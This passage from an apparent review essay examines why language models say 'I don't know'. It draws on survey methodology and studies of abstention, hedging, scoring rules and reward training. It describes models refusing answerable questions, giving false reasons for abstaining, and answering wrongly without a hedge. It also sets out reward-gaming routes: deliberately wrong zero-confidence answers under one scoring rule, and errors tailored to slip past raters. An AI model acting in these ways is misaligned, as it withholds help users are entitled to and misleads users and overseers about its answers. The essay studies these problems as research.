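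$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2(0.66) - 1 = 0.32.$$

On this reckoning, about a third of the abstentions hid an answer. The share runs from 5% to 67% across the six combinations.

Like Converse's black-and-white model, the formula divides respondents into those who have an answer and those who guess, and it has the same weakness. If a model had only a hunch on each puzzle, with a 66% chance of being right, its forced accuracy would also be 66% without it knowing any of the answers. Ling and colleagues' claim that 32% is a strict lower bound is therefore too strong. The true share could also be higher. If half-finished proofs mislead the model, so that its guesses are right only 40% of the time, $k$ is 43%.

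Either way, if a right answer gains a point and a wrong answer loses one, answering all the declined puzzles would have scored an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points each, while "unknown" scored nothing. Declining them as a group is better only if the threshold for answering is above about two thirds.

However, the models did not decline puzzles at random. The figures imply that they were right on 91% of the puzzles they answered, compared with 66% of those they declined. They also chose "unknown" for 85.1% of a separate set of puzzles whose premises did leave the conclusion open. "Unknown" was therefore a fair sign that a puzzle was hard for the model, though the model could often still get it right.

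### What the models took "unknown" to mean

In these puzzle sets, "unknown" is an official answer, meaning that the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that picks "unknown" after looking for a proof and failing to find one may have given a wrong answer rather than abstained. This would explain why the models attributed "unknown" to the puzzle almost every time. Removing the option forces a guess, but it also reveals that the conclusion can be proved or disproved.

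Ling and colleagues partly answer this. They replaced "unknown" with a meaningless word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose that word nearly as often, with the abstention rate changing by at most 6.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that an extra option can trigger abstention regardless of its wording, without any genuine uncertainty. But one model wrote that it could not determine the truth value from the premises, and then chose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". That model seems to have used the only available option to express "not settled", much as some survey respondents may use "neither support nor oppose" to say "don't know".

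The type of question made far more difference than the wording of the option. On four ordinary tests with four choices per question, adding "unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, even though the models didn't know all the answers. The table compares the two puzzle sets with LogiQA, one of the four ordinary tests, which uses logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams. Each cell gives the share of questions the model declined, followed by its accuracy on the rest.

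| Model | FLD | FOLIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42%, 92% | 19%, 94% | 4%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69%, 76% | 22%, 93% | 6%, 53% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39%, 88% | 15%, 94% | 7%, 74% |

Graham found that when many people say "don't know" to a survey question, those who do answer tend to be unsure. The two puzzle sets show a similar pattern. All three models declined more of the FLD puzzles and were less accurate on the ones they answered, although for DeepSeek the gap in accuracy is tiny. LogiQA breaks the pattern, because the models almost never abstained on it and made many more mistakes. A low abstention rate was therefore not a reliable sign that these models knew the answers.

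Training probably accounts for part of this. Ling and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the two smallest models, tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, it still raised accuracy, but most of the difference in abstention disappeared. The leading models of late 2026 may therefore be less prone to needless abstention, but the experiments did not include them.

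### Abstention and confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether abstention depends on how sure a model is or is only a reaction to the form of the question. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and first made the models answer all of them. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often such choices were right. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry."

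GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily Wikipedia supplied relevant text. When its confidence was ten points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, but it often answered when it was less confident than that and abstained when it was more confident.

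To test whether confidence causes the decision, Kumaran and colleagues altered another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was running. They recorded the numbers passing between its layers on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Without any change, the model abstained about 28% of the time. Adding the difference to its activity on 500 new questions cut that rate to 7.0% at the strongest setting, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

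This clearly shows that the researchers found something that controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. They chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstention option. The difference between the groups therefore includes the model's inclination to abstain, and adding or subtracting that inclination could change the abstention rate by itself. The first result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured the confidence that predicted later abstentions before they gave the model an option to abstain.

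A model that abstains when it is unsure may still have a good guess. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. If it did equally well both times on the questions it chose to answer, the remaining 33.7 percentage points of correct answers came from the questions it declined, so it got about 60% of those right when it had to answer.

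The 25% baseline for guessing among four options is too low here, because someone who knew nothing about the subject could often rule out one or two of them. An AI model wrote the wrong options, and only one of the three was meant to resemble the correct answer. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, one option was "Golden Gate". The formula puts the share of known answers at 46% if the baseline is 25%, but at only 19% if GPT-4o could always narrow the choice to two.

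DeepSeek's model abstained even more. It got 67.7% of the questions right when it had to answer, but declined 82% of them when it was allowed to. Even if it had originally been right on all of the 18% it still answered, it had been right on at least 61% of those it declined. A good score on a multiple-choice test does not mean that the model could have produced the answers without seeing them listed. Still, these abstentions look more like those of the Mechanical Turk workers, who had learned to avoid errors, than like those of people who don't know the answer.

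Kumaran and colleagues also told the models what confidence threshold to use. Both GPT-4o and DeepSeek abstained more when the threshold was higher, as they should, but GPT-4o remained much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. For DeepSeek the corresponding threshold was 76%, close to the ideal of 80%. A user who sees only "I don't know" can't tell which of these policies produced it.

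When the models were asked how sure they were, their ratings predicted whether they were right less well than the probabilities did, but the ratings still helped to predict abstention. A model may therefore abstain partly because it misjudges how likely it is to be right.

In HalluLens, a 2025 test that Nahar and colleagues cite, the largest Llama 3.1 model declined 57% of the questions it should have answered. That rate doesn't show how many of the answers the model had. Llama 3.1 models also don't always abstain this often. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter version abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for them to analyze.

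### Inside the decision

Models also make the opposite mistake of answering when they should abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of both mistakes inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that had an answer and questions that had none, for instance because the passage containing it had been removed.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an admission such as "I don't know":

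$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model is inclined to answer. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

$\Delta$ is approximately a sum of contributions from many small components in the model's layers. To find out which ones matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a setting between off and on, and adjusted the settings to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also steadily pushed every setting toward off, and in another toward on. They classed components that stayed on in the first run as promoting answers, and components that stayed off in the second as promoting abstention.

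In a typical model, only about 5% of the components promoted either answering or abstaining. The ones that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, and the ones that promote abstention mostly act later, when they are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. When the researchers strengthened the answer-promoting components tenfold, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions. Even when they strengthened the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold, the models still answered many questions that had no answer.

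Ling and colleagues also found that the shift toward abstention occurred in late layers in their logic puzzles. In the small open model Olmo-3-7B, adding the "unknown" option raised that word's score mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the version trained on example answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide from the components whether the model should answer. It cut abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points to 81.4%. The models therefore contain information about whether a question can be answered that isn't fully reflected in their replies. But "answerable" here means that an answer exists, not that the model would get it right, so these results don't show how many answers the models were withholding.

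### Thinking longer

If models used "don't know" to save effort, longer reasoning should replace needless abstentions with correct answers without reducing justified ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of the question, found that training for reasoning also removed justified abstentions. The study collected more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the owner hasn't given the dog's weight. It compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics problems with missing information, although mathematics was a main subject of their reasoning training.

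Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers biased the models toward definite ones.

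All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but newer work partly agrees. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models and found that they tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. They also reasoned for at least as long on the unanswerable ones. Survey respondents who say "don't know" to save effort finish early. The models showed no sign of doing this, although the comparison includes questions on which they failed to abstain.

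*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 18 models answer a question, say that it lacked information, or say that it was beyond their ability. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for recognizing its own limits, based on how many of its failures it labeled as beyond its ability and how often that label was right. On mathematics, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 without extended reasoning. The reasoning version scored 0.0, although it solved about as many problems. But reasoning raised a smaller Qwen3 model's score on factual questions from 55.2 to 65.0, and GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before it answers, had the best mathematics score, 89.5. The effect of reasoning varied, and how a developer trains a model to use it probably matters more than the reasoning itself.

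Ren and colleagues also found models that faulted the question when they lacked the answer. In one example, the models had to give the text of a joke that an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that lacked it often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". The special meaning of "unknown" could explain why models faulted the question in the logic puzzles, but not in this case, because here the models had a separate label for their own limits.

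None of these studies compared forced answers with and without room to reason, which would be the most direct test of whether models abstain to save effort. Kumaran and colleagues required the models to reply with a single digit, which left no room for reasoning.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

A model that doesn't abstain can still warn the user by hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) checked how often five open models hedged without being asked to. They used 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

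The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, with a range of 61% to 83% across the five models. They hedged wrong answers more often than correct ones (24.7% compared with 11.1%), and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. Users should therefore check unhedged answers as well as hedged ones. People tend not to check the unhedged ones. Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plainly stated answers nearly 90% of the time.

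When the key detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. They had to guess which chief the user meant, but only 5.7% of the answers mentioned an assumption or the missing detail. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

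The researchers may have discouraged hedging by telling the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and using the lowest reasoning settings available. They also counted an answer as "no hedge" whenever the raters did not code it as hedged, and the raters' middle category included both plain statements and statements with mild qualifiers such as "likely". The 75.3% would probably be lower with a stricter definition of "no hedge" and a more relaxed prompt.

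Sadi and colleagues also had some trouble measuring abstention. Both raters at first marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect answers. The researchers found this only when they checked the labels against their own rules, and they reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. The raters had agreed 92.5% of the time on which answers were correct, so their agreement rate would not have revealed the mistake.

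### Where the comparison with respondents fails

Some of the best evidence about why people answer "don't know" has no counterpart in models. A rise in "don't know" responses late in an interview suggests fatigue, but this test doesn't apply to a model that gets each question in a new conversation. A model also has no reputation to protect with an interviewer, so if it abstains more with some audiences than others, the cause must be its training or instructions.

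Another difference is that a respondent decides how hard to think, whereas a developer sets a model's reasoning budget and trains how the model uses it. Paying respondents to try harder doesn't change what they know, but changing a model's reward means retraining it, which may change its knowledge as well as its willingness to answer. If the model then abstains more or less often, the change may not come from willingness alone. Changing only the instructions or the reasoning budget avoids this problem.

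A follow-up question like the one in the British study of middle answers is also less useful for models, because they often give a false reason for abstaining. Researchers should check a model's explanation against what it does when it has to answer.

Other survey methods work better on models than on people. In a split-ballot experiment, each person sees only one version of a question, because anyone who saw both would remember the first. A model can answer both versions in separate conversations, so researchers can see which answers a "don't know" option removes. The forced-answer test also works better on models for this reason, as long as the baseline accounts for clues in the question and the choices.

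Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly, which could settle whether the 66% in the logic puzzles came from knowledge or from hunches. Suppose they put each declined puzzle to the model four times in different words, with only "true" and "false" as choices. If the model knows 32% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it should be right all four times on about 36% of the puzzles. If it has an independent 66% chance of being right each time, the figure should be about 19%. Converse had three interviews over four years to separate opinions from guesses, but researchers can question a model a hundred times in an afternoon. The test would still have trouble telling knowledge from a hunch that came out the same way every time, as people's views of the Monetary Control Act probably would have.

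## Whether scoring rules can make "don't know" informative

"Don't know" would be more useful if we knew how sure someone had to be before they would answer. A scoring rule can set that level. If answering improves people's expected score only when they are at least 75% sure, "don't know" should mean "less than 75% sure". This works only if they care about the score and can judge how likely they are to be right.

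### Paying people for "don't know"

Surveys normally don't pay for correct answers, so people can use a factual question to show support for their party. A Democrat who has no idea whether inflation rose under Ronald Reagan can say that it did. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested whether payments reduce this behavior. In one of their experiments, small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

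The payment for "don't know" matters most for people who have no answer. Paying only for correct answers gives them no reason to stop favoring their party, because a guess that favors it is as likely to win the money as any other. Suppose a correct answer pays 50 cents and "don't know" pays 15. The answer threshold is then 0.3, so someone guessing blindly among four choices, with a 25% chance of being right, earns more on average by choosing "don't know". The result suggests that much apparent disagreement about facts came from people who didn't know them. But someone who is 28% sure will also take the 15 cents, so a paid "don't know" can still hide a weak hunch.

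Many exams have instead penalized wrong answers, commonly by $1/(k-1)$ points on a question with $k$ choices. With five choices, a blind guess gains a point one time in five and loses a quarter of a point the other four times, for an average of zero. The answer threshold is $1/k$, so anyone who can rule out even one choice gains on average by guessing.

Cautious people often leave such questions blank. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice history questions from American college-admission tests. Without a penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, women skipped more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well. Differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

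### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument of a 2025 OpenAI preprint that models guess because of how developers train and test them. The researchers prove, under simplified conditions, that a model trained only to predict text will get arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

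Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but developers choose among training methods partly by test scores. Most tests count only correct answers, which puts the answer threshold at zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, might give any credit for "I don't know". Even there, abstaining could get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

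"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing, and that the scoring of the main tests should change. The argument that current scoring encourages guessing is convincing, but it doesn't show how much guessing comes from test scores and how much from human raters, who also tend to penalize abstention.

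### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each answer will be scored, which they call an open rubric. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing. The model should then answer only if it is more than 75% confident, just as it should if abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 3 points. The same question can also come with a rubric that rewards only correct answers, in which case the model should guess if it is unsure.

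This last version works as a forced-answer test. On SimpleQA, with no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When the question told it to guess, it abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right. Answering about 62% more of the question set therefore added only 5.8 percentage points of correct answers. If its accuracy on the questions it had answered before stayed the same, it got about 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. This is almost exactly what we would expect for short factual questions under the honest-report view.

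Other models withhold more answers. Claude Opus 4.5's scores imply that when the questions included no scoring rule, it abstained on about a third of them. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the questions included an instruction to guess. If it answered every question after that instruction, it was right on about 27% of those it had previously declined.

The main experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives accuracy and the net score, both out of 100. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

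| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy with the check, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated | Net score with the check, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, but when the question stated the scoring rule, it improved their scores at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. They take this as evidence that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. At a penalty of zero, however, they used a version of the check that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains, so the gain of 1 or 2 points there shows only that a second attempt helps.

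Stating the rule by itself also raised net scores by 3 to 20 points, but the models didn't become cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Models have hardly responded to penalties on other kinds of question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from school math, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time loses about 9 points per question on average. The type of question may explain part of the contrast with SimpleQA, since math problems and multiple-choice tests seem to prompt models to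 produce an answer more often than questions about obscure facts do.

A method called I-CALM also changes only the prompt. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at $(0.4+1)/(1+1) = 0.7$. Such a prompt can change when a model answers, but it relies on the model's existing sense of how likely it is to be correct. Most users never state a scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model needs a sensible default threshold.

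### Training with a penalty for errors

Training can set that default. Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the abstention scores higher. If the group contains an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention falls below average and becomes less likely, which somewhat discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer.

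They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents.

| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with 1 for correct and −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with 1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward halved the errors compared with the reward that ignores abstention, while reducing correct answers by less than 4 points. The model abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer.

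Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which put the confidence threshold for answering at 0.25 and 0.75. The model abstained more often with the higher reward, as it should, on 33.7% of the questions compared with 15.4%. They judged a reward of 0 best because it gave the highest net score. But the net score, like that reward, gives nothing for abstaining. If the test gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with 0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

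Reinforced Hesitation, the training method that Mohamadi and colleagues propose, varies the penalty for errors instead. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$, so the confidence threshold for answering is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They first trained a small model on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A penalty of 1 cut this to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

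The effects were smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. A penalty of 1 seems better for most uses, because it cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point.

Each of these models answers or abstains in the same way whatever the penalty for an error. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per puzzle when errors lost no points and −2.36 when each error lost 20, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 still scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. A developer would prefer a single model that adjusts to the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. Its abstention rate on MATH rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared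 with 34 across the separately trained models.

### When training collapses

These rewards can also produce a model that abstains on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical entrance exam questions. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen 3 4B abstained |
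|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Before this training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right when it couldn't abstain. It answered nearly everything when the threshold was below 47% and abstained on most or all questions at higher thresholds, almost as if it had the same chance of being right on every question. Qwen, which started at about 67%, abstained much less. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by several points, but that can't explain a change in the abstention rate from 0% to 100%.

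Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer an explanation. A scoring rule applies to one question at a time, but a training step on one question also changes how readily the model answers others. If it changes them all about equally, the model's average success rate $p$ decides which way training goes. Answering pays on average when $p$ is greater than $\lambda(1-p)$, so abstention should take over once the penalty exceeds

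$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 45% chance on the rest. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%, so it should answer the first half and abstain on the second, for an average of 0.25 points per question. But answering everything averages $0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2$ points, so early training pushes the model away from answering in general. It may stop answering the easy half before it has learned to tell the two halves apart.

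Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school math with a model that got 70% of its answers right, which puts the predicted limit $\lambda^*$ at about 2.3. The model collapsed into abstention in both runs with a penalty of about 9. It kept answering in the one run with a penalty of about 3, slightly above the limit. Their explanation is that a model can improve during training, so answering may start to score better on average than abstaining before the model collapses.

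The puzzle experiments fit this account. With a penalty of 10, the model's abstention rate on easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell to about 10%, while it kept abstaining on nearly all the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. A model that does this no longer attempts problems, so it can't learn to solve them.

One remedy is to reward attempts generously at first and then cut the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic problems where the safe option was an unproved claim rather than "I don't know". Models that got the lower reward from the start gave the honest verdict on only 4% to 15% of the relevant problems at their lowest point, while models that had the generous phase first never fell below 67%. The equivalent for abstention would be to raise the penalty for errors gradually, which they did not test.

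Training can also make a model stop abstaining. On open-ended math problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and afterward it never abstained. They then gave it examples labeled "I don't know" for the questions it had got wrong, followed by the same kind of training. With an abstention reward of −0.5, it abstained on 44% of the problems, but only 39% of its remaining answers were correct, whereas abstaining at random would have kept accuracy at about the original 50%.

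A model may also learn from different rewards than the ones stated. Standard GRPO divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, so in a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, a penalty of 10 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Bottman and Oblomkov leave out this division and show that including it moves the threshold. Wei and colleagues include it, so the real threshold in their training may not be 0.5.

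### New subjects

A threshold learned on one subject may not carry over to another. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on three other sets of factual questions. The models made fewer errors on all three but still answered too often on some. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the Llama model without retrieved documents got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. It should have answered only when it was more likely to be right than wrong, but it was right on only about a third of the questions it answered.

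The same method did not reduce the model's accuracy on school math, which was 83.0% before training and 84.6% after. R-Tuning, a rival method, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed to answer correctly. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the math problems and got 2.4% right. It had learned to say "I don't know" in general, even to problems it could previously solve.

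Transfer between similar subjects looks easier. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the trade-off between errors and abstentions on one set of medical questions also held on a second set the models had not seen.

### Not knowing and not trying

We can roughly estimate the share of declined questions a model could have got right by comparing a version that nearly always answers with one that abstains. The estimate is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of abstentions added. Except for GPT-5-mini, the two versions are separately trained models, so differences in ability could affect the estimates.

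| Model and test | Answer threshold | Right when it answers | Estimated right on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | Not stated | 43% | 9% |
| TruthRL, CRAG | 0.5 | 74% | 16% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 1, MATH | 0.5 | 93% | 16% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 1, puzzles | 0.5 | 95% | About a third |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 10, MATH | 0.91 | 96% | 75% |

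In each case with a known threshold, the declined questions as a group fall below it, so abstaining on them made sense under the rule. But the last model answers "I don't know" to problems it could probably get right three times out of four. A user who doesn't know the threshold would badly misread that answer.

These estimates don't show whether a model could answer if it tried again. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so the model could solve about four in five of the puzzles it had first declined. Its "I don't know" often meant that one attempt had failed and that more effort would have produced an answer, much as Krosnick argued about survey respondents.

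The three-level rewards give an abstention the same score whether the model worked on the question for an hour or not at all. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards evidence of effort on questions that have no answer. The model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what information is missing, which it can hardly do without working on the question.

On questions that do have an answer, the same method gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". A model that recognizes a problem as solvable but can't solve it therefore scores higher by guessing. The method can teach a model to spot impossible questions, but it also discourages the model from saying "I don't know" when a question has an answer it can't find.

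### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer could instead have the model answer every question and say how sure it is, and leave the threshold to the user. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, rewards accurate confidence as well as correct answers. In the form that Wei and colleagues give, the reward is

$$r = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

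If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2.$$

The average reward is highest when $c=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. That maximum is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by looking for a better answer.

A scoring rule can easily lack that second incentive. SaySelf, another method that Wei and colleagues describe, uses $1 - 2(z-c)^2$, which gives a wrong answer with zero confidence a score of 1, the same as a correct answer with full confidence. A model could therefore get full marks by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. RLCR's formula would give those answers 0, so it gives a model more incentive to try to answer correctly.

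Mohamadi and colleagues compared their Reinforced Hesitation models on MATH with a model trained in the style of RLCR that abstained below a confidence threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. Kalai and colleagues also caution that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always being wrong and always reporting 0% confidence, but it will still mislead users who ignore the warning.

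### Questions nobody can check

All these rewards depend on recognizing correct answers, and grading mistakes change the threshold for answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule, their model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording.

To see how this happens, suppose a checker accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, answering pays when the checker is more likely to accept the answer than to reject it, so when

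$$p > \frac{0.5 - f}{s - f}.$$

With a perfect checker, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. If the checker accepts only half of the correct answers and no wrong ones, the threshold rises to 1 and the model should never answer. If it accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones, the threshold falls to 0.17. Human raters who often miss convincing errors resemble this last checker. If they accept half of the wrong answers, guessing always scores better on average than saying "don't know".

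A developer could correct for this by having raters judge answers to questions with known answers, which would show how often they accept errors. If they accept 40% of wrong answers and all correct ones, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.4 would bring the threshold back to 0.5. But raters may miss more errors on questions that nobody can check, and the developer has no way to measure how many more. A model in training will also tend to learn to give the kinds of wrong answers that raters accept, so the developer would have to keep measuring the error rate.

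Raters who can't judge answers and only guess cause a different problem, since they would give a model no reason to improve even if their average marks were about right. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar case by comparing a real checker with a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that the average reward was the same at first. In nine pairs of runs where the reward for attempts was slightly too low, five of the models trained with the checker improved enough to remain mostly honest, while all nine trained with the lottery collapsed.

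For some yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers can be proved. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, for example, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov found that if the reward for the unprovable answer is too high, models learn to give it even when it is false. They showed this with logic problems in which they deliberately left one claim unchecked. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of models that had learned to do this could still separate true cases from false ones, although the models' answers no longer did.

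When neither side can check an answer, a developer can train on questions that have known answers and hope that the threshold carries over. This can fail badly, as R-Tuning did on school math, and the developer might not notice the failure on questions without known answers. The developer can also ask the model twice and have it abstain when its answers disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did. This method needs no answer key and can catch a birthday that changes with each attempt, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time.
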